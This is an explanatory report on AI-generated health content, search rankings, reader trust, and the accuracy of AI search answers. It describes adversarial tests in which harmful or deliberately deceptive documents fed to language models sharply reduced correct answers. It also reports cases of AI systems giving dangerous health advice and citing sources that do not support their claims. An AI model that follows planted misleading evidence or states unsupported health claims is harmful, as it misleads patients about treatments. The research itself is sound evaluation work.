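Graphite found that human-written articles ranked above AI-generated ones for the same search phrases in live Google results. This does not contradict the laboratory results, because the pages competed under different conditions.

A laboratory ranker gives an anonymous site and a federal agency the same score for the same text. Google also considers factors other than the text, and generally treats a new page initially as about as good as the other pages on its domain. An article from NCCIH therefore starts with an advantage over one on a week-old supplement site. Links and the behaviour of earlier searchers may widen the gap, and Google's spam rules remove some AI pages. Laboratory rankers have no equivalent of these signals or rules.

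Content farm articles may also lack the kind of sources behind the AI text in these studies. The AI pages in the NAVER experiment drew on pages that Google had already ranked in its top ten, and the rewritten passages in the retriever tests kept the meaning of good originals.

Part of the advantage that human-written articles have in live search results may have nothing to do with quality. These articles are older on average and have had longer to collect links. If an editor reworks an AI draft until a detector labels it human, any high ranking it achieves is credited to human writing. Graphite cautions that ranking depends on many hidden factors and that the effect of any one is hard to isolate.

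Operators can also acquire the reputation signals they lack by buying established publications, as Brown Brothers Media did. The rule on expired domains does not obviously cover a site that is still running. In a data void, these signals are weak because few reputable sites have covered the subject and few people have searched for it. The ranking of pages about shilajit and sertraline therefore depends more on how well the text matches the query, which is closer to the laboratory conditions under which AI-generated pages did best.

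## How poor results change what readers believe and do

In experiments, people who see mostly wrong search results judge medical treatments less accurately than people who see no results. A single wrong answer shown above the search results can also mislead people. Poor pages could also waste readers' effort or make them distrust reliable sources, but researchers have studied these effects much less. There is little evidence on how often wrong beliefs from AI-generated text lead to physical harm.

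### Pages of mostly wrong results

In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) asked 60 university students whether ten treatments work, including melatonin to prevent jet lag and cinnamon for diabetes. Five of the treatments work and five do not, according to Cochrane reviews, which combine evidence from clinical trials.

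1. For two of the treatments, each student answered without any search results.
2. For the other eight, the student saw a page of ten results. Either eight were correct and two wrong, or the reverse. The first correct result was in either first or third place.
3. The student could open the results, which were copies of real web pages, but could not run another search.
4. The student then chose "helps", "does not help" or "inconclusive".

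The researchers called an answer harmful if it was the opposite of the truth. "Inconclusive" counted as incorrect but not as harmful.

| Search results | Correct answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong, first correct result in third place | 23% | 41% |
| Mostly wrong, first correct result in first place | 23% | 35% |
| None | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly correct, first correct result in third place | 59% | 13% |
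| Mostly correct, first correct result in first place | 70% | 6% |

Students who saw mostly wrong search results did worse than chance, which would be 33% correct with three possible answers. On cinnamon, which does not help diabetes, half the students were right without any results, and none were right after seeing mostly wrong ones. When results were mostly wrong, students who said they knew a treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for other students, but even they did no better than students who had seen no results.

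For a treatment that does not work, eight out of ten search results could easily be wrong. Pogacar and colleagues cite earlier research on a major search engine, in which about 81% of the top ten results for a treatment reported that it helped.

The experiment predates modern language models, so it measures the effect of pages with incorrect information that were not AI-generated. Students answering set questions may also take less care than patients deciding about their own treatment.

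### One wrong answer above the links

Search engines often show a featured snippet, a short extract from a web page, in a box above the other results. *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements* (Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, 2022) tested the effect of these snippets on 96 UK adults, using four of the same treatments. Participants answered each question before and after seeing a results page.

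The share of correct answers rose from 60.4% to 75.0% when people saw a correct snippet and fell from 62.5% to 32.3% when they saw a wrong one. Average confidence rose to 4.89 out of 7 whether the snippet was correct or wrong.

The published significance tests appear to count each answer ten times, once for each result on the page. Both changes remain statistically significant after correcting for this. But participants could not open any of the results, which may have made the snippet more influential than it would be in real life.

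A wrong snippet lowered people's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a correct one raised it by about 15. Very roughly, then, snippets would have to be right two-thirds of the time to leave people, on average, as well informed as before they searched. An audit of Google's AI Overviews, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), found inaccurate or misleading information about a fifth of the time.

 

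If AI answers were right four times in five and had the same effects as these snippets, they would leave people better informed on average but would badly mislead some of them. The comparison is loose because an answer can contain an inaccuracy and still reach the right conclusion.

Direct answers also influence people's views outside medicine. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found that people tended to adopt the position presented in a snippet on debated topics such as school uniforms, and to use its reasoning when they explained their views.

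*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 261 people, is the closest test of an AI answer. Each person used a search engine built by the researchers to look into one of three questions: whether antioxidants help female subfertility, whether melatonin helps jet lag, or whether traction (stretching the spine) helps low back pain. Of the three treatments, only melatonin works. One group saw ordinary links, and another also saw an AI overview. The researchers had instructed the model behind the overview to give the wrong answer when someone asked the medical question directly.

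A third group saw the same overview next to a chatbot that coached people in checking sources but did not answer the question.

| Group | Opened at least one result | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | 85.2% | 65.9% |
| Links and wrong overview | 64.2% | 43.2% |
| Links, wrong overview and coaching chatbot | 42.4% | 52.2% |

Confidence was about the same in all three groups. The coaching did not reliably improve accuracy, perhaps because people spent about three minutes on the chat and then opened fewer pages. The trial had no group with a correct overview, so it shows the effect of a wrong answer but not whether overviews help or harm people overall.

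Participants also tended to believe that treatments work. Based on the reported percentages, about 111 of the 120 wrong answers concerned the two useless treatments. When people clicked on a result whose summary gave a plain yes or no, they chose a "yes" 97% of the time, although "yes" summaries were only about twice as common as "no" summaries. This tendency helps supplement sellers, who nearly always claim that their product works.

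### Whether readers recognise AI-written health text

Readers might treat AI text with more care if they could spot it, but participants in a 2023 study by Spitale and colleagues struggled to do so. The study showed 697 people short posts in the style of Twitter, some written by people and some by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Participants also believed GPT-3's false posts more often than false posts written by people, according to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026).

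Posts of that length give readers few clues about whether AI wrote them, and a full web article might offer more. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) notes that very few studies have tested whether people can recognise AI-written health information. More recent experiments mostly measure trust instead.

In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants trusted text from a language model more than text from health professionals. But they gave higher trust scores to text labelled as coming from professionals (4.04 out of 5 on average) than to text labelled as coming from AI (3.82), regardless of who wrote it. If the groups were of equal size, the published averages imply that AI text scored about 4.06 with a professional label and 3.87 with an AI label. An invented doctor's byline could plausibly give an AI-generated page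 a similar small advantage.

In *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification*, clinicians and carers of children with asthma rated Chinese-language leaflets without knowing who had written them. Their ratings of the AI and expert versions did not differ significantly.

In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026), 774 people read short texts about nutrition. Telling readers that AI had produced a text did not change how much they trusted it or intended to act on it. But only 41.5% of the readers who were told this noticed it, so a label can fail because people overlook it.

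Poor results matter largely because readers may not recognise bad advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants imagined being patients and rated how likely they were to follow an answer. The average ratings were 3.68 for doctors' answers, 4.00 for accurate AI answers and 3.85 for inaccurate AI answers, and the differences were not statistically significant.

### What people report about trust and clicking

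The public appears more sceptical in surveys than in the experiments. YouGov found that 28% of Americans trust AI search, the lowest share in 19 markets, according to Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*. In a separate YouGov survey of 2,494 US adults in July 2026, a third saw no advantage in using AI tools for health information.

People who search for symptoms report mixed results. EMARKETER's *Google’s AI-generated responses to users’ health queries aren’t very helpful—yet* describes an April 2025 survey of more than 1,600 US adults. About 45% said that AI responses sometimes gave them the answer they wanted, 26% said often and 4% said always. These figures measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a wrong answer if they don't know it is wrong.

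People who are generally sceptical may still be misled by a particular answer. Many Americans encounter AI search summaries without choosing to. In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,153 adults, 65% said they saw them at least sometimes.

Most people also say that they check the sources. Tobitt (2025), in *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview*, reports a poll of 1,000 US adults for a marketing agency:

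- 13.3% said they clicked on a website link every time after reading an overview.
- 30.5% said they often did.
- 41.5% said they sometimes did.
- 10.3% said they rarely did, and 4.4% never.

Browsing records suggest that people click far less often. Fortune reported that only 8% of users opened an ordinary link after an AI summary. Both findings can be true, since someone who opens a link after one overview in ten can honestly answer "sometimes". The browsing records are the better guide to what happens after a typical search, though health searches may differ from others.

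Medical Economics reports that 65% of survey respondents usually click through to trusted websites. EMARKETER, apparently describing the same survey, gives 65% as the share who had seen AI responses, so one of the two may have attached the number to the wrong question.

### Lost effort and distrust

Song and Jiang (2022), in *How Misinformation Density Affects Health Information Search*, measured how much effort poor results add to a search. They gave 60 students in China ten minutes to research each of two questions, one of which was whether aspirin helps with dandruff and white hair. Software filtered the search results so that 12%, 55% or 90% of the relevant pages were false.

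Students whose search results were 90% false ran over 50% more searches than those whose results were 55% false, yet learned less. They did not rate the search engine significantly worse, so they may not have noticed the problem. Students with 55% false results learned about as much as those with 12%. This suggests that enough sound pages can offset many bad ones, but a data void lacks those sound pages.

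Every student searched for ten minutes, so the experiment measured extra effort but not lost time. It also used pages with false information, whereas much low-quality AI content is merely empty or repetitive. It remains unclear how much time readers lose on accurate pages with almost no information.

Evidence on whether false results make readers distrust accurate ones is more reassuring. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments on Covid-19 searches with 3,196 people. The researchers put a false result in one of the top three places on some pages and asked people how trustworthy individual results were. The false result did not lower trust in the accurate ones below it.

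A vague warning that the results might come from unreliable sources lowered trust in accurate results. The warning resembled one Google appears to have dropped in August 2024. The false results in the first experiment made extreme claims on social media, and participants in all three experiments strongly distrusted the false results. A polished AI article might be harder to dismiss, and years of seeing bad pages could affect trust in ways a single session cannot show.

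### Whether cross-checking protects readers

Many people use more than one source. The participants Wardle and colleagues observed chose their tools according to how serious and urgent the question was. In the 2026 trial by Bink and colleagues, participants who opened at least one result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. Pogacar and colleagues also found that participants made more clicks when they answered correctly (3.7 on average) than when they gave a harmful answer (3.0).

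These comparisons do not prove that opening pages improves accuracy, because more careful people may both click more and reason better. Searching online to check a misleading news article can also make people more likely to believe it, according to five experiments described in Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*. This was particularly likely when people copied distinctive keywords from the article and so found more pages like it. The articles were not specifically about health, but searching for a supplement's brand name could lead people into a data void in the same way.

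*Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) simulated a diligent searcher who reads further down the results to compare answers. The extra reading did not reduce wrong decisions. Between 10% and 15% of the search results gave an incorrect answer, and many of the top pages gave no clear answer. Comparing pages helps most when their authors worked independently, because rewordings of the same article add no new evidence.

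A chatbot may serve some readers better than a list of links. Wardle and colleagues cite research in which language models slightly outperformed search engines on health questions. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, adds that studies of older models may overstate the failures of newer ones. Replacing ten mediocre pages with one good answer could prevent more wrong beliefs than it causes, but readers who get a bad answer are less likely to see a page that contradicts it.

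### From wrong beliefs to injuries

A wrong belief harms someone's health only if they act on it. In a US survey cited by Wardle and colleagues, about 31% of people who had used ChatGPT for health information said they had changed their medication because of it, and 36% said they had requested a referral. The survey does not show whether the advice was wrong or the changes were harmful.

Individual cases show that serious harm is possible. Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old Chinese student with a rare cancer, found a hospital through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Pogacar and colleagues report that Wei's family spent 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) there on an experimental treatment that did not help. Wei died in April 2016, long before AI could produce articles cheaply.

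In a more recent case, a 60-year-old man asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. According to DeVerna and colleagues, he followed its advice, replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned of ChatGPT's role only after days of treatment and could not retrieve the conversation. Neither case involved an AI-generated web page or book.

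Baydili and colleagues conclude that very little evidence connects AI-generated misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm. They caution that relevant studies may exist outside the literature they reviewed. Search records cannot easily supply that evidence. *Interactions between Health Searchers and Search Engines* (2017) explains that when people behave differently after a search, the records cannot show whether the results caused the change or the people were already inclined that way.

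DeVerna and colleagues argue that the harm is largely invisible. Doctors note their advice in a patient's file, and a harmful drug can lead to an official report, but usually only the company that runs a chatbot has a record of its advice. Confident writing also gives people no sign that anything is wrong, so they don't complain. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a symptom, they may never connect that conversation with a late diagnosis.

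The lack of injury records is a good reason to collect them, but it is not evidence that the harm is large. If nobody records these injuries, there will be no records whether they are rare or common.

The argument also applies less fully to web pages than to private conversations, because anyone can save a public page and check its claims while it is still online. But the link between a page and a patient is usually missing, since the patient may not remember which site gave the advice.

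Doctors can diagnose bromide poisoning without knowing what the patient read, so a large rise in unusual poisonings should appear in hospital statistics. A rise in late diagnoses of common diseases would be much harder to notice, because late diagnoses already happen for many other reasons.

DeVerna and colleagues propose giving people access to their own health conversations with AI systems, and reporting harmful exchanges the way doctors report harm from drugs. Hospitals could extend this to web pages by asking patients what they had read and saving a copy. To calculate a rate of harm from these reports, researchers would also need to know how many people followed similar advice safely, and how many avoided an injury because a page or chatbot told them to see a doctor.

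## What AI search answers do with poor sources

In one experiment, language models that had to answer a general health question from a single inaccurate page were wrong more than half the time. Adding an accurate page prevented some of the errors caused by the inaccurate one, and a large majority of accurate pages prevented nearly all of them. Live AI search systems usually draw on several pages, so one inaccurate page doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. But the links in an answer often don't support the claims beside them, so readers can't easily tell when a bad page has led to a wrong answer.

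### Which pages health answers cite

Four audits have examined the sources that Google's AI Overviews cite on health questions. In the most detailed, *Does the Citation Matter?*, researchers at Northwestern University sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing language models. They compared the pages each overview cited with the first five ordinary search results.

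*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care. *Information diversity and authority shifts in Google's AI overviews* (Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2026) used 900 health queries. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) used the largest sample. Deda works for SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking how often AI answers cite a site.

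| Audit | Searches | Overview appeared | Overlap with ordinary results | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | 3,611 in US English, September 2026 | 96.4% | Overviews cited 44.4% of the top five results | More commercial health publishers, fewer academic and government sites |
| Hu and colleagues | 1,508 in US English, April 2025 | 84% | Not reported | 17% of citations of the commonest sites went to shops, social media and the like, against 35% of ordinary results |
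| Sünkler and colleagues | 900 on Google US | 87.7% | 46.2% | YouTube was the second most cited site |
| Deda | 50,807 in German, December 2025 | Over 82%, from separate research by SE Ranking | 36% of cited pages were in the top ten results | YouTube was the most cited site, with 4.4% of citations |

Sünkler and colleagues report an "AI prevalence" of 87.7%. This appears to be the share of searches that showed an AI answer, not the share of cited pages that AI wrote.

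The overlap figures use different denominators. In the Northwestern audit, overviews cited 44.4% of the top five results, but these made up only about 27% of the pages cited, because overviews that gave sources cited 8.5 on average. In the German searches, 74% of the cited pages were in the top hundred results, so someone who typed the same query would almost certainly never see the other quarter. Query fan-out is a likely reason, since a page can rank well for one of the extra searches without ranking for the original question.

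These sources are worse than the ordinary results on some measures and better on others. The Northwestern researchers scored pages on six signs of credibility, such as naming a qualified author and disclosing funding. The overviews' sources scored lower on four, but the largest gap was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Hu and colleagues rated the 144 most common sites by type and found that overviews cited fewer shops and social media pages than the ordinary results. These findings could both be right if Google's overviews rarely cite the least reliable kinds of site but cite commercial health publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, more often than hospitals and government agencies.

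Deda reports that two-thirds of the German citations went to sites without strong medical safeguards. That figure reflects the type of publisher, not the accuracy of the pages. The "more reliable" group includes online pharmacies and private clinics but apparently not public broadcasters, one of which was the second most cited source. Deda did not sort the ordinary results the same way, so the figure can't show that the overviews chose worse sites. Of the 25 YouTube videos the overviews cited most, 24 came from hospitals, clinics and other medical channels, but those 25 make up less than 1% of the YouTube links.

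*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that AI answered 1% of Covid searches on Google in 2024 and over 66% in 2025. It also found that AI search returned significantly more low-credibility sources than traditional search.

### Clinics that sell the treatment

Someone who asks a chatbot whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease may well get links to clinics that sell stem cells. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers asked six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links. Businesses selling treatments accounted for 23.4% of them, or about two of the nine links in an average answer, while government and other public institutions accounted for 3.7%.

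Businesses selling treatments made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% of those from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok.

About 17% of the links to businesses led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics had published pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. Content farms choose their subjects in the same way, but clinics can do this without AI.

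An AI search system that rarely cites AI-generated pages can still send readers to sales pages. Of the four systems that Allaham and Diakopoulos audited, ChatGPT had the lowest share of AI-generated health sources, at 6%, but in the other audit nearly a quarter of its links about stem cells led to sellers. The two audits used different questions, and a link to a clinic does not prove that the answer recommended the treatment. But a reader who sees only a small link beside a confident statement may not notice that the source is a seller.

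### Links that do not support the claim

A parent asked Google whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction. *Does the Citation Matter?* looked for such gaps using HallOumi, a model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement. HallOumi sorted 24,060 statements from the overviews as follows.

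| Type of statement | Share |
|---|---|
| Cited, and a cited page supports it | 24% |
| Cited, but no cited page supports it | 27% |
| Cited, but at least one page was unreadable and the others do not support it | 11% |
| Factual, with no citation | 21% |
| Headings and conversational text | 18% |

HallOumi was stricter than human coders, who found support for 67 of 100 sampled statements, compared with HallOumi's 54. After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements HallOumi could check, with an error range of 45% to 69%. A reader who followed every link would find support for roughly a third of the overview's statements, excluding headings and conversational text, and perhaps also for some whose sources the researchers could not read.

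Unsupported claims are much less common in general searches. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* that one claim in nine lacked support from its sources. The Northwestern researchers suggest that simpler questions and a different checking model explain much of the gap. In their results, support fell from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex.

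Overviews gave no sources on 17.6% of the high-risk questions, such as those about possible emergencies, and on 6.4% of the low-risk ones. HealthBench questions are longer than ordinary searches, though. On those of 44 words or fewer, only 5.8% of overviews lacked sources, and the rate differed less between high-risk and low-risk questions.

### How accurate the answers are

Physicians wrote a scoring guide for each HealthBench question. An answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for advising someone who missed a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to take a double dose. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was used to score 3,474 overviews with these guides. In a check on 3,000 examples, its ratings matched physicians' ratings slightly more closely than the physicians' ratings matched one another.

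The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They did better on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), and missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost. The completeness score is somewhat harsh because the scoring guides were meant for longer chatbot replies, and the overviews averaged 283 words.

Inaccurate or harmful claims are more worrying. Physicians had listed specific claims to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one of them. That is about 13% of all the overviews graded, but the true share could be higher because the other questions had no such claims listed. In emergencies, 94.9% of 413 answers told people to seek care with the right urgency, and about 21 did not.

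Chatbots have also performed poorly in testing. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports that a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". *Confident answers, shaky facts* (epocrates, 2026), which gives the total as 250 answers, highlights particular risk in nutrition, stem cell therapies and performance supplements, all subjects on which sellers publish a great deal.

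One might expect overviews with well-supported statements to be more accurate, but the Northwestern researchers found no relationship (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without any sources scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness combined, against 39.2% for those with sources. The researchers offer several explanations:

- The retrieved pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus, so following them closely does not help.
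- Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may rely mainly on what it learned in training.
- Gemini may write the answer first and then attach pages that seem to match it.

If either of the last two explanations is right, poor sources do less damage than their place in the answer suggests, but readers can learn little from the links about where the answer came from. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations, but asking Gemini the same questions with search turned off would help.

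### The Guardian's examples and Google's reply

The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that a Google AI overview had advised people with pancreatic cancer against eating fatty foods. Standard guidance is the reverse, and specialists warned that patients who followed the overview might be more likely to die, according to HT World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Patients who eat too little fat may become too weak for treatment. Another overview gave misleading information about liver blood tests, which could have led people with serious liver disease to think they were healthy.

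According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026), Google replied that the vast majority of its overviews were factual, that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. Within about ten days it had removed some of the health summaries, as reported in Gregory's *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (2026). Gregory's later article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, accused the company of giving too little prominence to warnings that its medical answers may be wrong.

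The newspaper's examples show that serious errors occur but not how often. A cancer charity noticed that repeating a search produced a different summary with different sources. This also affects the audits, because a single search records only one of several answers Google might give.

In the audit by Hu and colleagues, 322 results pages had both an AI overview and a featured snippet, and the two were inconsistent on 32.3% of them. They flatly contradicted each other, such as "safe" against "unsafe", on only 1.8% of the 322 pages. They gave numbers that did not overlap on 18.7%, and differed in other ways on 11.8%, such as in the conditions they set or how serious they made a risk sound.

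On 20.5% of the 322 pages, the overview and the snippet gave opposite answers or numbers that did not overlap, so they could not both be right. If overviews and snippets are equally accurate, as Google maintains, each must have been wrong on at least 10% of the pages. The minimum may be lower, because some questions, such as how long baby acne lasts, have no single correct number.

In Google's favour, it evidently withholds some of the bad answers it generates. In the same audit, the researchers found 157 overviews that Google had hidden from users but that were still in the code of results pages. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Of the hidden overviews that could be compared with a snippet, only 31% agreed with it, against about two-thirds of the visible ones.

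About 89% of the visible overviews did not suggest consulting a health professional. Some questions hardly need that advice, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for when an answer should include it.

### One question and one document

Audits of live systems cannot isolate the effect of a bad page because the researchers do not control which documents the model receives. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) chose the documents given to the model.

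1. They took questions about treatments from two public collections made for testing search systems. The 2020 collection supplied 22 questions about Covid-19. The 2021 collection supplied 27 about other treatments, such as zinc supplements in pregnancy.
2. For each question, they selected up to ten helpful and ten harmful web pages. Human assessors had already judged the helpful ones correct and credible, and the harmful ones contrary to medical evidence.
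3. They gave a model the question with one of these pages, and repeated this for every page. They also asked each question with no page.
4. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each answer treated the remedy as effective. The answer counted as right if this matched the medical evidence.

GPT-5 gave the following shares of right answers to neutrally worded questions.

| Questions | No page | One helpful page | One harmful page |
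|---|---|---|---|
| General health (2021) | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
| Covid-19 (2020) | 86.3% | 94.8% | 80.2% |

A harmful page about general health lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about 38 percentage points, while a helpful one raised it by 17. The other five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered correctly 34% to 38% of the time when given a harmful page. Random guessing would do better on questions with two possible answers, although a model that declined to take a side was presumably marked wrong.

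The small number of questions makes the figures less precise than they look. When the models answer without a page, each general question counts for 3.7 percentage points, and the margin of error around the 81.6% runs from 67% to 96%. Pages about the same question are also not independent, so the published margins for answers based on a page are probably too narrow. But a 38-point drop that is similar across all six models is hard to attribute to chance.

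On Covid-19, a harmful page lowered GPT-5's score by only 6 points and the other models' scores by 16 to 33. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models harder against misinformation about the pandemic than against myths such as duct tape curing warts. The documents could also explain the difference between topics, because the Covid pages came from news sites and the others from the web at large. If training is the reason, models are likely to handle questions about obscure supplements worse, since developers have had little reason to prepare for them.

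The researchers also tested texts that a language model had written specifically to mislead. When given the most persuasive kind, GPT-5 answered correctly less than 3% of the time on general health questions and 31% of the time on Covid-19 questions. An ordinary content farm that publishes unchecked text is unlikely to mislead as effectively, but a seller defending a product could try to.

These figures are all for models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5, the newest model in the experiment, did about 6 points better than GPT-4.1 when given a harmful page on general health. Newer models may resist bad pages better, but that modest gain is no reason to assume the problem has gone away.

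### Mixed evidence and leading questions

AI search systems seldom rely on one page, so Amirshahi and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 several documents at once. When they paired the most persuasive deceptive text with a helpful page, the share of correct answers to general health questions rose from 1.7% to between 39% and 45%. The order of the two documents made little difference. The wording of these questions favoured the correct answer.

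They then supplied ten passages, either eight helpful and two deceptive or the reverse, the same split Pogacar and colleagues had used with students. GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly when most passages were helpful, but it got as few as 4% of the general questions right when most were deceptive, even when the wording favoured the right answer. Weaker deceptions did less harm. Students shown mostly wrong results were still right nearly a quarter of the time. The comparison is rough because the students saw real pages and had three possible answers, but the model seems to follow the majority more closely than people do.

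The larger group of passages always came first, so this test can't fully separate the effect of the number of passages from the effect of their order. The published percentages are consistent with only about 23 general questions, so a single answer would shift the result by more than 4 percentage points.

In the last test, a ranking model chose the ten passages. Deceptive texts took about 94% of the places on general health, and GPT-4.1 answered 13% of the neutral questions correctly. Deceptive texts already made up about 77% of the collection, with six for every helpful page, and the ranker increased their share. In the NAVER experiment, by contrast, deliberately false pages stayed a minority of the top ten and reduced accuracy only slightly.

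The wording of a question also affects accuracy. For treatments that do not work, the researchers wrote misleading questions in which someone says a doctor recommended the treatment and asks how it works. When GPT-5 was given no page, this wording cut its accuracy on general health from 81.6% to 66.7%. With a harmful page, accuracy fell from 43.4% to 36.5%. With a helpful page, it stayed at 98.7% despite the misleading wording. The wording affected some smaller models more. Given a harmful page, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 was right 53% of the time when the wording favoured the truth and 23% when it did not.

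Hu and colleagues found less of a problem in live overviews. They asked 118 questions in three versions, for example whether infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for them and whether it is unsafe. The tone of the answers did not shift significantly with the tone of the question (p = 0.08). The questions' wording was milder than an invented recommendation from a doctor, and Google may also have retrieved enough good pages to outweigh the wording's influence.

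The controlled experiment shows that documents can determine the answer, while the Northwestern audit finds no link between accuracy and support from the cited pages. Both can be true, because most HealthBench questions cover subjects that a model has learned a good deal about and for which Google can find many reasonable pages. Neither is true of taking shilajit with sertraline, so a model may have little other information to weigh against the one page that answers the question directly.

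### When reputable sites block AI crawlers

Site owners can tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away, or block their requests. If an AI search system cannot fetch a page, it uses the next matching page instead, so the effect on the answer depends on what that page contains.

Suppose a system reads five pages for each question. If NCCIH blocked its crawler, the answer to the magnesium question would suffer little, because hospitals and other agencies have published similar advice. For the question about shilajit and sertraline, two of the five pages might be reliable and the other three from shops. If one reliable site blocked the crawler, the other would still provide a warning, but if both did, only the shop pages would be left. The paired-document results suggest that losing the last reliable page does far more damage than losing one of many.

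Content farms and supplement sellers have little reason to block crawlers, because a citation may bring them customers. A farm can also reword a careful publisher's article before the publisher blocks crawlers, or copy it by hand afterwards. The AI system may then cite the reworded version, including any errors the farm has added. Blocking also does not remove what a model has already learned from a site in training.

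The audits of live answers reveal little about the size of this effect. In the Northwestern audit, overviews left out 55.6% of the top five results. Some of those pages may have belonged to sites that restrict AI use, but the researchers did not separate them from pages that Google passed over for other reasons. Some pages in the study blocked the researchers' software, so a site that allows Google may still block others. Different AI systems could therefore use different sources to answer the same question, depending on which companies each site allows.

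In an open letter, Liver UK (2026), Cancer Research UK, Macmillan and others asked the British government to set safety standards for AI health information and called for answers based on trusted UK sources. They also noted that people often get the answer without visiting the site it came from. A charity can block crawlers to protect its visits, but this makes it harder for AI systems to use the sources the letter recommends. Commercial publishers have a stronger reason to block crawlers because they lose income as well as visits.

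### When models retrieve their own articles

If someone asks a chatbot for the best sleep supplements and publishes the reply online, the same chatbot may later retrieve that page. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulates what happens when this cycle repeats. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a marketing agency with a commercial interest in how AI answers present brands. None of their test sets was medical. Most questions asked for comparisons, such as the best video games of all time, and the rest were open-ended, such as how to improve one's personal branding.

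Each simulation followed the same basic procedure:

1. The researchers collected pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question.
2. They had a model answer the question ten times from those pages.
3. The model expanded one or more of its answers into online articles.
4. The researchers put these articles among the sources, and the model answered ten more times. They repeated this for up to 30 rounds.

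In one version, the new articles replaced all the sources at once. In another, they replaced one source per round. In the third and most realistic version, the original pages stayed available, and a search tool chose the best-matching passages from them and the new articles.

The researchers counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same items, and an open-ended question as collapsed when every pair of answers they checked said essentially the same thing. By these criteria, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. The published results imply that about 8% were already collapsed at the start. A control run without the model's own articles did not collapse.

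| Simulation | Model | Comparison questions collapsed | Open-ended questions collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all sources | GPT-5.2 Chat | 88% | 91% |
| Replace one per round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 88% | 95% |
| Replace one per round | Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 69% |
| Replace one per round | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 98% |
| Search old and new | GPT-5.2 Chat | 77% | 75% |
| Search old and new, larger sample | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 83% |

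After one of GPT-5.2 Chat's own articles replaced a single source, 23% of the comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29% after its articles replaced every source.

The model's tendency to cite its own articles seems to drive this. In the second round, GPT-5.2 Chat cited 38.9% of the articles it had written, compared with 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated and 7.4% of those classed as human. Its own articles answered the question more directly, which explains part of the gap. But even among sources with top scores for directness, organisation and relevance, it cited its own almost three times as often. AI authorship alone made no measurable difference. About 39% of the original sources were already AI-generated, yet few answers had collapsed before the model's own articles were added.

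The experiment cannot show whether the model recognises its own style or simply agrees with its own conclusions. It also did not test whether one company's model favours articles written by another's. This matters because an operator may write articles with one chatbot and reach readers through a different one.

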